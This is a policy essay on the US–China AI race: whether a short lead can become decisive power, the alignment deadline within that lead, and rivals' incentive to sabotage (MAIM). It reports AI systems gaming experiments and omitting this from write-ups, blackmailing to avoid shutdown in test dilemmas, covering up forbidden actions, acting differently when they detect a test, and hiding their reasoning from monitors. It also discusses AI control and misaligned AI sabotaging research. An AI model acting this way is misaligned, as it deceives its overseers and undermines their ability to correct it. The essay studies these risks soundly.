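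As written, Plan A is gentler than a ban imposed by the winner of a race. Other countries follow the rules in return for access to AI and a share of the wealth, but they have no real vote. A government that wanted its own superintelligence might see little difference between the two. The difference would be larger for the two great powers, which would accept the same limits and let each other's inspectors in.

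## Whether a lead in AI can become decisive power

A government that could win decisive power would have less reason to accept the limits of a deal like Plan A. But the American lead is only about six months, and it is in software. Before the United States could dictate terms to China, that lead would have to grow into a large gap in capability, and the gap would have to give the United States the power to disarm or coerce a country with nuclear weapons. Even if American AI became far better than Chinese AI, China might still be able to destroy American cities.

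### How months could become a large gap

The lead could grow because AI increasingly does AI research, which is how an intelligence explosion would start. The *Technical primer*, published in November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), says that AI agents already write code and run experiments, and in some projects propose ideas, but people still set priorities and judge results. AISI thinks progress could slow as well as speed up.

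To see how acceleration affects a lead, suppose a follower repeats everything the leader does exactly nine months later. If one unit is a month of progress at the leader's pace so far, the leader starts nine units ahead. The table gives the gap in units if the leader's pace stays the same, doubles once now, or doubles now and again every nine months.

| Months from now | Steady pace | One doubling | Repeated doubling |
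|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 9 | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| 18 | 9 | 18 | 36 |
| 27 | 9 | 18 | 72 |

With repeated doubling, the leader advances by 2 units a month, then 4, then 8. After 27 months it has reached level 135, while the follower is at level 63, which the leader reached nine months earlier. The gap of 72 units equals six years of progress at the old pace. Measured in months, however, the lead stays at nine throughout. An enforcer in this position would have a much larger advantage but no more time to use it.

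The effect of acceleration on a lead depends on when the follower speeds up. If both sides double their pace at the same moment, the gap stays at nine units, but the follower needs four and a half months instead of nine to reach the leader's present level. Shared acceleration therefore shortens a lead measured in time.

Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions the assumption that at some point each new level of AI will defeat the level just below it. A system at level 30 might dominate a country whose AI was at level 15, but have no such power over one at level 29. The paper cites Brundage and Werner's argument that large leads are hard to get because extra compute and data bring diminishing returns. Followers can also copy some of the leader's improvements through distillation. The paper accepts that large leads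 may become easier to get if AI keeps finding more efficient algorithms, since those gains might not depend on ever more compute and data.

### How fast the leader is speeding up

The best evidence of acceleration is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, compute and the use of AI.

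METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). In the main published measurement, scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

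METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could argue that AI progress had made a single jump and otherwise kept the same pace. The acceleration is clear only when one includes the models that Anthropic keeps for internal use. A rival government that relies on public benchmarks may therefore underestimate how far behind it is.

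A serious limitation of METR's result as evidence about the race is that it covers only one company. METR gives no separate estimate for any Chinese developer, so the result cannot be used to judge whether the gap between the two countries is growing. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that the index understated the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Another is that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic's own benchmarks are also becoming too easy for its models, and METR is unsure how well the scores reflect ability in messier work.

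Readers cannot check the conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company redacted it on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. If so, a good part of Anthropic's lead consists of knowledge that a competitor could use as soon as it found out.

What matters most for the strategy is whether the pace will double again. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tries to work out how much help from AI the first doubling required. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her reasoning goes roughly like this:

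1. Capability grows through more training compute and through better methods. Growth in compute did not speed up, so for overall progress to double, methods had to improve more than twice as fast. Allowing for uncertainty about the doubling itself, she uses a range of two to three times.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of work × compute. With no extra compute, tripling the rate takes nine times as much work, and doubling it takes four times as much.
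3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the researchers probably need to work about ten times as fast as they would without AI.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is surprisingly close. But the third step also means that AI has to help more and more just to keep progress at double the old pace. If AI improves faster than ideas become harder to find, the acceleration will compound, and Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. If AI improves more slowly than that, progress will slow down again.

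### Whether AI can invent methods by itself

Research could accelerate much further if AI no longer needed people to supply the ideas and check the results. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether AI could work without this help by asking two models to match a recent human invention they had never seen, a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access, and had to think of an idea, write the code, run the experiments and interpret the results (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*).

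OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved at most 35% of the human technique's gain, or 15% after adjusting for how much slower its method made training. Even this small improvement seems to have come from methods that Sol already knew. Anthropic's Fable 5 found nothing useful. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, although their transcripts show they knew this would inflate the results. Sol's write-up omitted the repeated runs, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A laboratory would have to check all such work by hand, which would offset some of the time saved.

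The human paper was probably in newer models' training data, but they still could not fully match its result. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly copying the technique. Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several failed experiments. Models therefore struggled both with finding a good idea and with implementing one.

This is compatible with METR's estimate. An AI can save researchers an enormous amount of time without being able to replace them, and METR reports that AI does not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human involvement. Epoch AI's test does not show a permanent limit either, since it covers only one invention in one area of AI research, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have.

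### Theft as an equaliser

A follower could close a large gap overnight by stealing the leader's model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that AI companies cannot currently prevent theft by a capable state. They cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level protects against the most determined state operations. AI companies are generally thought to be at the second or third level, and a few months of quick fixes are very unlikely to take them to the fourth. The thief would still need the skill to run and improve the model, though the model itself might help with that.

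*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China gets it first. China probably plans to do the same if the United States gets it first.

But a stolen model might not keep the two sides equal for long. Suppose the follower in the table steals the leader's model after 27 months of repeated doubling, closing a gap of 72 units. The leader still has more compute, and Parrack estimated that at equal capability a leading American laboratory would do research about 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. If the leader advances at 16 units a month and the follower at about 8.4, the gap is back to 68 units after nine months. Without the theft it would have been 144. So a follower with less compute would have to keep stealing to keep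 up. A leader that improved its security after the first theft could recover, but it would have lost months that it may have wanted for safety work or for putting pressure on its rival.

### Whether better AI could overcome nuclear weapons

Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence could destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before anyone launched them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also think AI could weaken deterrence. Better intelligence gathering might reveal where a country hides its weapons, and autonomous systems might disable its command network. They see this as a danger of the race, because a government might be more willing to strike first if it even believed a rival could do these things.

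The political scientist James Fearon disagrees in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection published by RAND and Perry World House. He uses "AGI" broadly enough to cover superintelligence. He argues that nuclear weapons were revolutionary because they let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating the enemy's army. North Korea has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. American superiority has not noticeably helped Washington make North Korea stop developing them, which is a discouraging precedent for enforcing nonproliferation through superior strength.

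To escape this situation, the owner of a superintelligence would need either a strike that destroyed practically all of a rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence. Fearon thinks both are unlikely. The strike would require thousands of things to go right at once, and nobody could rehearse it under real conditions. If it had 1,000 independent steps, each with a 99.9% chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be about 37%. A real plan could tolerate some failures, but the attacker would still have to estimate its chance of success without a full test. Even a small chance of losing several cities might deter the attacker.

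The rival would also respond. It could hide its weapons better, deploy decoys, isolate its command systems from computer networks, and find delivery methods that the defence was not built to stop. Fearon thinks a state could do much of this without AGI. He cites RAND researcher Edward Geist for the stronger claim that it may be impossible for any computer to combine enough sensor data to find every weapon.

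Supporters of a race can answer that a superintelligence might discover a means of attack nobody has imagined. Fearon admits he has no defence against an AI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he thinks sensible policy discussion is impossible if people may credit AI with any power that physics allows. Racing for such powers would not make much sense either, because nobody could safely trust their own government with them.

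The better objection is that some of the countermeasures Fearon relies on take years to build, whereas a fast-moving leader could gain decades' worth of ideas in months. However, Fearon points out that new ideas need engineering, production and training before they can be used in the field. The leader would have to build and deploy a complete system for disarming its rival before its lead ran out, while the rival would have to keep just a few weapons safe. The delay therefore seems to favour the defender, except against an attack that needs only software. Fearon expects such an attack to disrupt command systems only temporarily, so the attacker would still have to follow it with physical force or overthrow the government.

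An enforcer might not have to disarm its rival, since it wants the rival to stop certain AI projects, not give up territory. Fearon compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger one if it cares more about the outcome. A country that saw superintelligence as one useful technology among many might give it up under pressure. But a government that shared the belief behind the enforcer's strategy, that superintelligence confers overwhelming power, would think its survival was at stake. It would accept a very high risk of nuclear war, which would make it harder to coerce.

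Fearon's argument also weakens the case for entering the race. If better AI cannot overcome a nuclear deterrent, China could not conquer the United States by building superintelligence first. Fearon worries more about terrorists and other small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. That danger would still justify some form of nonproliferation, and he thinks the United States and China may share an interest in it, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. But he expects AI nonproliferation to be much harder to monitor, because the same research probably has enormous benefits.

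### Slower routes to power

AGI could still change the balance of power between countries without defeating anyone's nuclear forces. CNAS lists five ways it might do so: economic growth, influence over the information people receive worldwide, new military capabilities, loss of control over AI, and the political effects of these changes at home and abroad. Some of these could leave the country that wins the race weaker than before, for example if AGI escaped its control or put large numbers of its people out of work.

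A lead in AI does not automatically become decisive power. CNAS stresses that a country would have to apply AGI to specific, valuable tasks, and at a lower cost than the alternatives. That may sometimes be unworkable. Bauschard complains that Amodei's warnings about a Chinese lead leave out manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances, which also determine how much a country can do with a better model.

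The history of earlier technologies suggests that turning a lead in AI into decisive power takes time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Ding and Dafoe, who studied how general-purpose technologies affected military power and doubt that countries can quickly turn AI into dominance. Military strength depends largely on manufacturing the most important weapons in great numbers. Robotics has advanced more slowly than software, so it may hold manufacturing back. Fearon adds that carrying out even a brilliant design requires thousands of small decisions by people and organisations with different goals.

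If AI spreads slowly through an economy, the country that uses it best may gain more than the one that invents it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* reports that middle powers such as India, Japan and the European Union are hoping for something like this. Slow adoption would be bad for a country that wants to enforce nonproliferation, because an advantage that took ten years to show up in factories and armies would come too late to stop a rival nine months behind from building its own superintelligence.

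A superintelligence that could design and run its own factories, which past technologies could not do, might greatly shorten the delay. But existing industry would still have to build the first factories, and China's industry is very strong.

### What would settle the dispute

More assessments like METR's, repeated every few months at several companies, would show whether a lead of months is turning into a large gap. Another doubling of Anthropic's pace by late 2027 would be strong evidence that acceleration compounds. A return towards the old pace would suggest that ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI is improving. The pace of Chinese companies matters just as much, since the gap grows only if they do not speed up too. Researchers should therefore track the gap in capability as well as in months. Epoch AI plans to repeat its test. If a model matched a human invention it had never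 seen, that would remove one of the main reasons to expect human speed to keep limiting research.

Power over a nuclear state is much harder to measure, because only a war would fully test it. One useful sign would be how long an AI-designed weapon takes to go from first drawings to deployment in large numbers. If that took years, the countermeasures Fearon describes would probably arrive in time, but if it took only a few months, his argument would be much weaker. Another sign would be if a country with much better AI got a nuclear power to give up something the nuclear power considered vital, as the United States has failed to do with North Korea.

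But most of the evidence would be secret. A government that learned how to disarm its rival would have good reason to hide the method so that the rival couldn't fix the weakness. The winner might therefore be unable to show the losing side the proof of defeat that Aschenbrenner's offer requires.

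## Why the winner must solve alignment within its lead

A superintelligence strong enough to disarm rival states could also overpower the government that owns it, so the leader must align a system of that strength before any rival catches up. The leader's deadline depends on how fast its rivals are moving. If alignment isn't ready by then, the leader must either use a system it doesn't trust or let the rivals catch up. If governments had agreed to a halt instead, researchers could keep working on alignment for as long as the halt lasted, even if the problem turned out to be harder than expected.

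### The condition the leader has to meet

Suppose the leader has just built an AI strong enough to enforce a ban, but hasn't aligned it yet. Let L be the lead, which here means the time until a rival has an equally strong AI. Let A be the time needed to align the system, and E the time needed to build and use the means of enforcement, such as weapons, sabotage tools or monitoring equipment. The strategy can succeed only if

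A + E ≤ L

If the leader is nine months ahead and needs three months for enforcement, it has six months to solve alignment. That is a short time for a problem researchers have worked on since the early 2000s, but AI could do much of the research. If AI made safety research ten times as fast, six months would yield as much progress as five years at the old pace, while a threefold speedup would yield eighteen months' worth.

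The result changes a lot with the assumptions. In the table, enforcement takes three months except in the last row.

| Situation | Months left for alignment | Progress at three times the old pace | Progress at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-month lead | 6 | 18 months | 5 years |
| Six-month lead, roughly the present one | 3 | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| Nine-month lead, but rivals slow down by a third | 10.5 | 2.6 years | 8.8 years |
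| Nine-month lead, but rivals slow down by half | 15 | 3.8 years | 12.5 years |
| Nine-month lead, but rivals double their speed | 1.5 | 4.5 months | 15 months |
| Nine-month lead, but enforcement takes nine months | 0 | None | None |

Halving a rival's speed more than doubles the time available for alignment. The rival needs eighteen months to do what it would have done in nine, and enforcement still takes three, so the time for alignment rises from six months to fifteen. This effect is a large part of the case for export controls. Amodei told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that supporting the controls did not conflict with his worry about a race, because he was worried about what would happen if the United States and China were equally matched. But the sabotage in the AI Futures Project's Plan B slows China by tens of percent at best, which is closer to the table's third row than its fourth.

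The leader might sometimes be able to go slowly without losing its lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of rough research notes that accompany *AI 2040*, considers a world where American security is bad and Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked models and algorithms. If American companies slowed down in that world, China would slow down too, so the companies could drop to the pace China would manage by itself and use the extra time to prepare. But the same leaks would be disastrous for an enforcer that had already built its decisive system.

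Rivals can also speed up. METR's estimate that the pace has doubled covers only Anthropic, but Chinese companies could get similar help from their own AI. If that doubled their speed, the leader would have only six weeks for alignment, and even a tenfold boost to safety research would yield little more than a year's progress.

Three months is probably optimistic for enforcement against a nuclear power, given how long it takes to build and deploy new weapons. The leader could save some time by preparing for enforcement while it worked on alignment, but then an AI it didn't yet trust would be designing its weapons.

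### Whether AI could do the research in time

The assumption that AI can speed up safety research tenfold matters most. Part of the work may not go any faster, because someone has to wait for a training run to finish or check a result by hand. If that part originally took a fifth of the time, speeding up the rest tenfold would make the research only about 3.6 times as fast overall. Six months would then yield 21 months of progress instead of five years. Even if AI did the rest instantly, six months would yield only two and a half years of progress.

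There is some good evidence that AI can do alignment research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to reduce ten known problems, one at a time, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour on one chip, and tried to improve the model's scores on publicly available safety tests without making it less capable. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers had up to eight hours to devise their own methods.

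The best AI methods beat the human ones. They also worked on a test the agents hadn't used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Giving the agents human ideas to start from didn't help. For problems like these, a large speed-up already looks plausible.

But Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because a benchmark can show whether a method works. Researchers have no such benchmark for supervising an AI whose work humans can't judge, or for getting it to reveal what it knows. On these tasks an automated researcher could be dangerous, because people might not notice its mistakes. An enforcer would need to solve this kind of problem, and it would be relying on an AI it hadn't yet aligned for the answers. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 appears to sabotage the alignment research it is supposed to be doing.

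### How much time alignment needs

People who expect AI to become extremely powerful soon still disagree by years about how long alignment will take. In his November 2026 essay, Amodei argues that the risk of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice, and thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". He doesn't say how long this would take, though in September he had written that an extra year or two could help a great deal.

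Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project the next day. He thinks that making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, so he expects it would also require an agreement with China. He reads Amodei as implying that a slowdown in the United States alone would probably be enough, but acknowledges that Amodei never says so.

Lifland doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. His estimate already includes that speedup, so a supporter of the race can't divide it by ten and fit the result into six months. If alignment took three more years with AI's help and enforcement took another three months, the enforcer would need a lead of 39 months.

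Some of the disagreement is probably about what remains to be done. Amodei mostly lists things that a careful developer can choose to do. If they are enough, a leader with a few spare months might manage them. Lifland thinks important knowledge is still missing, and no government can be sure of making a scientific discovery by a deadline. The two may also have different standards. Lifland wants high confidence before anyone builds an AI that could threaten human survival, while Amodei wants the risk to be very small but doesn't say how sure developers must be of that.

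A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog sets out a position between these two, which it calls the "Bumpers" worldview. On this view, existing methods can probably align early AGI systems adequately, at least under ideal circumstances, without any deep breakthrough. But researchers are unlikely to understand the risk well enough in the short term to predict whether a particular attempt will work. The post acknowledges that this largely gives up on principled arguments for high confidence in a system's safety.

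That trade-off might be acceptable for an ordinary product, but it is much worse for an enforcer, which would use its system to overpower every government that might otherwise help stop that system. The claim also concerns early AGI, and an enforcer would probably need a much stronger system. A leader might use aligned early AGI to help align its successors, but that would take up more of its lead.

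The slowdowns now under discussion would not add much time. Amodei has proposed waiting 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to help improve later ones. Lifland's group modelled this wait starting in January 2027 and applying to every small improvement, which he considers a generous assumption. In the model, the wait delays full automation of AI research by about two months and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait that Anthropic is trying out would delay these by about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout. The group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks this is a slight underestimate.

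These figures are medians of wide distributions, and two extra months could still be valuable. But if the leader slows down and its rivals don't, the extra time comes out of its lead.

### What current models show

Developers have become better at aligning existing models. In one set of tests, researchers put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by doing something clearly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut it down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, to behave better. Before this training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over three such tests.

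The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar stories in which an AI resisted the temptation, which reduced misbehaviour only to 15%. When the AI in the stories also gave good reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%, and more of this data lowered it to about 1%.

They then tried examples less like the test, in which a human faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This also reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, using one twenty-eighth as much data, and the model did better on a broader audit. It seems to have learned something from giving advice that carried over to acting by itself. In a separate experiment, they trained a model on documents about how Claude should behave and on stories about admirable AI systems, and its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

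This is the best current evidence for Amodei's view, because researchers greatly reduced failures that had looked alarming by improving the training data. But the same work shows that a good test result can mislead. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas like those in the test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from its training. A leader in a hurry might well mistake that kind of improvement for a solution to alignment.

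Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), at the same company, was less hopeful. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take.

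Checking whether training has worked is also getting harder. Developers have relied heavily on reading the reasoning that models write before answering. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Rendall and colleagues report that leading models can often tell when they are being tested, and sometimes behave differently as a result.

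Lindsey's team studies the inner workings of models, so it might be able to detect bad intentions that a model doesn't write down. Over the past year, the team has moved from mainly seeking a full understanding of how models work towards research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Some of this work might still not be ready within the six months the enforcer has in the example.

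None of this shows how a superintelligence would behave once it really could overpower its owner. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic staff, evhub (2025) considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is still very worried about future ones. The enforcer's plan depends on those future models.

### Enforcing the ban with a weaker AI

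The leader would have an easier alignment problem if it could enforce the ban with something less than superintelligence. Yudkowsky objects that an AI weak enough to be safe is too weak to stop other projects. But a state already has powers that a laboratory lacks, so it could stop them with a weaker AI than a laboratory would need.

The roadmap summarized in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* includes a version of this idea. It distinguishes aligning an AI from controlling it, where control means using monitoring and restrictions to prevent serious harm even if the AI has bad goals. A leader could stop at the most capable AI it could still control and use many copies of it to gain a military advantage. The copies might develop missiles and drones for attacking data centres, or missile defences that would weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent. They could also design better equipment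 for verifying an agreement.

An untrusted AI is better suited to building weapons than to doing alignment research, because people can more easily check whether a drone flies than whether a theory about an AI's goals is correct. In the inequality, A would then be the time needed to control a strong AI, which might be much shorter than the time needed to align a superintelligence.

But E would probably become longer. A weaker AI would take longer to invent weapons, and factories would still have to make them. The leader's rivals would also be closer to matching its AI, since the leader would have stopped improving it. The roadmap warns that misaligned AI systems could hijack the weapons, and says such plans work much better with more time and more support from the US government.

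Even a successful attack of this kind would only delay the leader's rivals. The leader would have to keep using the weaker AI to hold them back until someone solved alignment for stronger systems. That might be enough if the world needed only a few years of enforcement. If alignment takes decades, as Barnett and Scher think it may, the leader would have to enforce the ban for that long against countries with strong reasons to resist it.

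Researchers could also try to improve the people instead of the AI. If they could turn human minds into software, those minds might work fast enough to supervise AI without having to trust its judgement. The roadmap gives a very uncertain estimate of three to five years for this, which is far longer than a nine-month lead. The estimate assumes quite powerful AI at the start and an enormous effort that might cost trillions of dollars.

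The roadmap's main plan assumes that a responsible company is ahead by 1 to 12 months and is willing to slow down for several months to make its AI safer. The company spends most of its lead on a pause, then hands over the management of AI development to AI systems that it hopes are aligned. It has to save some of its lead so that these systems can proceed safely or find a way to stall competitors. Even under these favourable assumptions about the company, the notes say that the most likely result is arguably a takeover by misaligned AI.

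In one of the roadmap's better outcomes, the leader finds a way to align AI that adds little expense or delay and gives it to its competitors, who have good reason to use it. Nobody would then need to stop the competitors' projects for fear of misalignment, although Herd's worry about aligned AI in hostile hands would remain. If the method makes AI much slower or more expensive, competitors in a hard race won't use it. The danger of misaligned AI then gives the leader a stronger reason to stop them, but the leader is also less able to do so, because its own AI is slower or more expensive while they catch up.

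### How the race itself uses up time

In a real race, the leader would be under pressure not to spend its whole lead on safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety, so each side has a reason to move people and money away from safety research. Secrecy makes matters worse, because researchers in rival countries can't easily learn from one another's failures. Rendall and colleagues also quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's warning that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

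A negotiated slowdown could instead speed up safety research everywhere. According to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an account of an interview with Kokotajlo, Plan A should do this by making the leading developers publish their training methods and alignment techniques. Kokotajlo thinks loss of control is more likely than not under present race conditions, because progress would be too fast and the AI systems' work too complex for people to understand.

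*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this pressure. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

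When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. Here μ is how much capability matters relative to safety in deciding who wins, e is the enmity between teams, and n is the number of teams. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, the chance of disaster falls to zero, because neither gains enough from winning to justify any risk.

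When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team chooses s = Δ/e, again up to 1, where Δ is its capability lead over the runner-up. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a bigger lead allows more caution. But the runner-up is often close behind, and then the leader takes large risks. In the example with two teams and maximum enmity, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information about capabilities could make a race more dangerous.

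The model assumes that the teams cannot agree to stop and that enough caution always removes the risk completely. If Lifland is right that researchers still lack important knowledge, even a leader that took every precaution it knew of could cause a disaster. The model also treats enmity as fixed, although a plan to enforce nonproliferation would probably change it. A country that expects the winner to dictate terms, and perhaps to overthrow its government, has much more to lose than one that expects only to come second. If enmity doubles on both sides, the leader needs twice the advantage in capability to be equally careful. An offer like Aschenbrenner's could reduce enmity again, but only if the rival believed it.

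## Whether rivals would attack before losing the race

A country that expected the winner to overthrow its government could attack the leader's project while it was still strong enough to do so, as well as take greater risks with its own AI. Katzke and Futerman raise this objection to racing in general, but it is stronger against a leader that plans to use its victory to stop everyone else from building superintelligence. That leader would risk war with rivals trying to prevent its victory and, after winning, with nuclear powers that refused to obey the ban.

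### Why a promise of restraint is hard to believe

War is so destructive that both sides can usually do better with a deal. Suppose the United States promises to respect China's independence after winning the race, and in return China leaves American data centres alone. China has to keep its side of the deal while it can still seriously harm the United States, but once the race is won, it can no longer punish the United States for breaking its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, and it can lead to war even if the promise is sincere.

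In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review of the debate over such attacks, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do before its victory that would bind it afterwards. One possible exception is to build an American AI that would refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and would block any attempt to build a replacement without that rule. Delaney doubts that the United States would accept such a strict constraint. China would also have to check that the system it had inspected was the one in use. And the United States would be deliberately building a superintelligence that resisted its owners, which is what alignment researchers are trying to avoid.

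China might still hope that the winner would leave it alone. Delaney notes that a country able to defeat any adversary might not be able to do so with negligible expense and losses. A country in the middle of an economic boom might not want to spend resources overthrowing the Chinese government, particularly if a few Chinese missiles could still reach American cities. But a winner that enforces nonproliferation has less freedom to leave China alone, because it has to make sure that nobody there is building superintelligence.

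A rough calculation shows what China's choice depends on. Let independence be worth 1, subjection 0 and nuclear war −1. If China waits, it is subjected with probability d. If it attacks, nuclear war follows with probability w. If there is no nuclear war, the attack removes the danger with probability s, or fails and leaves China facing the same risk d. Waiting is then worth 1 − d, and attacking is worth (1 − w)(1 − (1 − s)d) − w. In the table's first row, d and s are both 50% and w is 10%. Each later row changes one of these numbers.

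| Case | Waiting | Attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Risk of nuclear war is 20% | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Attack has only a 20% chance of working | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Risk of subjection falls to 25% | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Risk of subjection rises to 90% | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an American promise could prevent an attack even if China didn't fully believe it. In the fourth row, halving the risk of subjection is enough. Near-certain defeat is so dangerous because, with a 90% risk of subjection, China would attack even if the chance of nuclear war were as high as 29%. The results also depend heavily on how bad China's leaders think nuclear war would be. If they rate it at −5 instead of −1, waiting is better in every row.

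### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known argument that rivals would attack appears in *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025 by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that any state that tries to gain a monopoly on superintelligence must expect rivals to wreck its project before it succeeds. Rivals have reason to do this because the state may dominate them if it can control its AI, and the AI may destroy them along with the state if it can't. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, in which neither side dares launch a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate.

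Hendrycks thinks that running thousands of AI systems that do AI research entirely by themselves, for example, should trigger sabotage. He expects such an effort to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. The responses escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres and their power supply, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Starting with mild measures gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether those measures are enough.

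Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that states will find themselves in MAIM and should try to make it more stable. They share the enforcer's aim of keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, but they expect the great powers to restrain each other and advance slowly together, without any of them ever winning. Someone who wanted this to work might make choices that a racer would reject. Delaney suggests building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that an attack on them would kill fewer people. Delaney also suggests stopping short of the best possible security, which Aschenbrenner wants, so that rivals could see what was happening and use cyberattacks instead of missiles.

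Delaney splits the prediction into three claims and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true: about a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about 25% for the whole prediction. The same figures imply a 17% chance that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. Some of those cases would end in a limited war or a stalemate, but supporters of racing should probably worry more about this outcome than about the United States backing down.

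The American lead is also about six months, so an attack that barely met Delaney's standard would use up all the time the leader had for alignment and enforcement.

### Objections to MAIM

A threat deters only if the other side knows which action will trigger it and the side making the threat can see when that action happens. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, finds that MAIM fails on both counts. AI takes over research gradually, so a government can move towards full automation in steps that each look too small to justify an attack. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and they often make a model more capable after its main training is over. A foreign government has to judge all this from outside. It might demand inspections under threat of sabotage, but without inspections it couldn't detect the violation it was threatening to punish.

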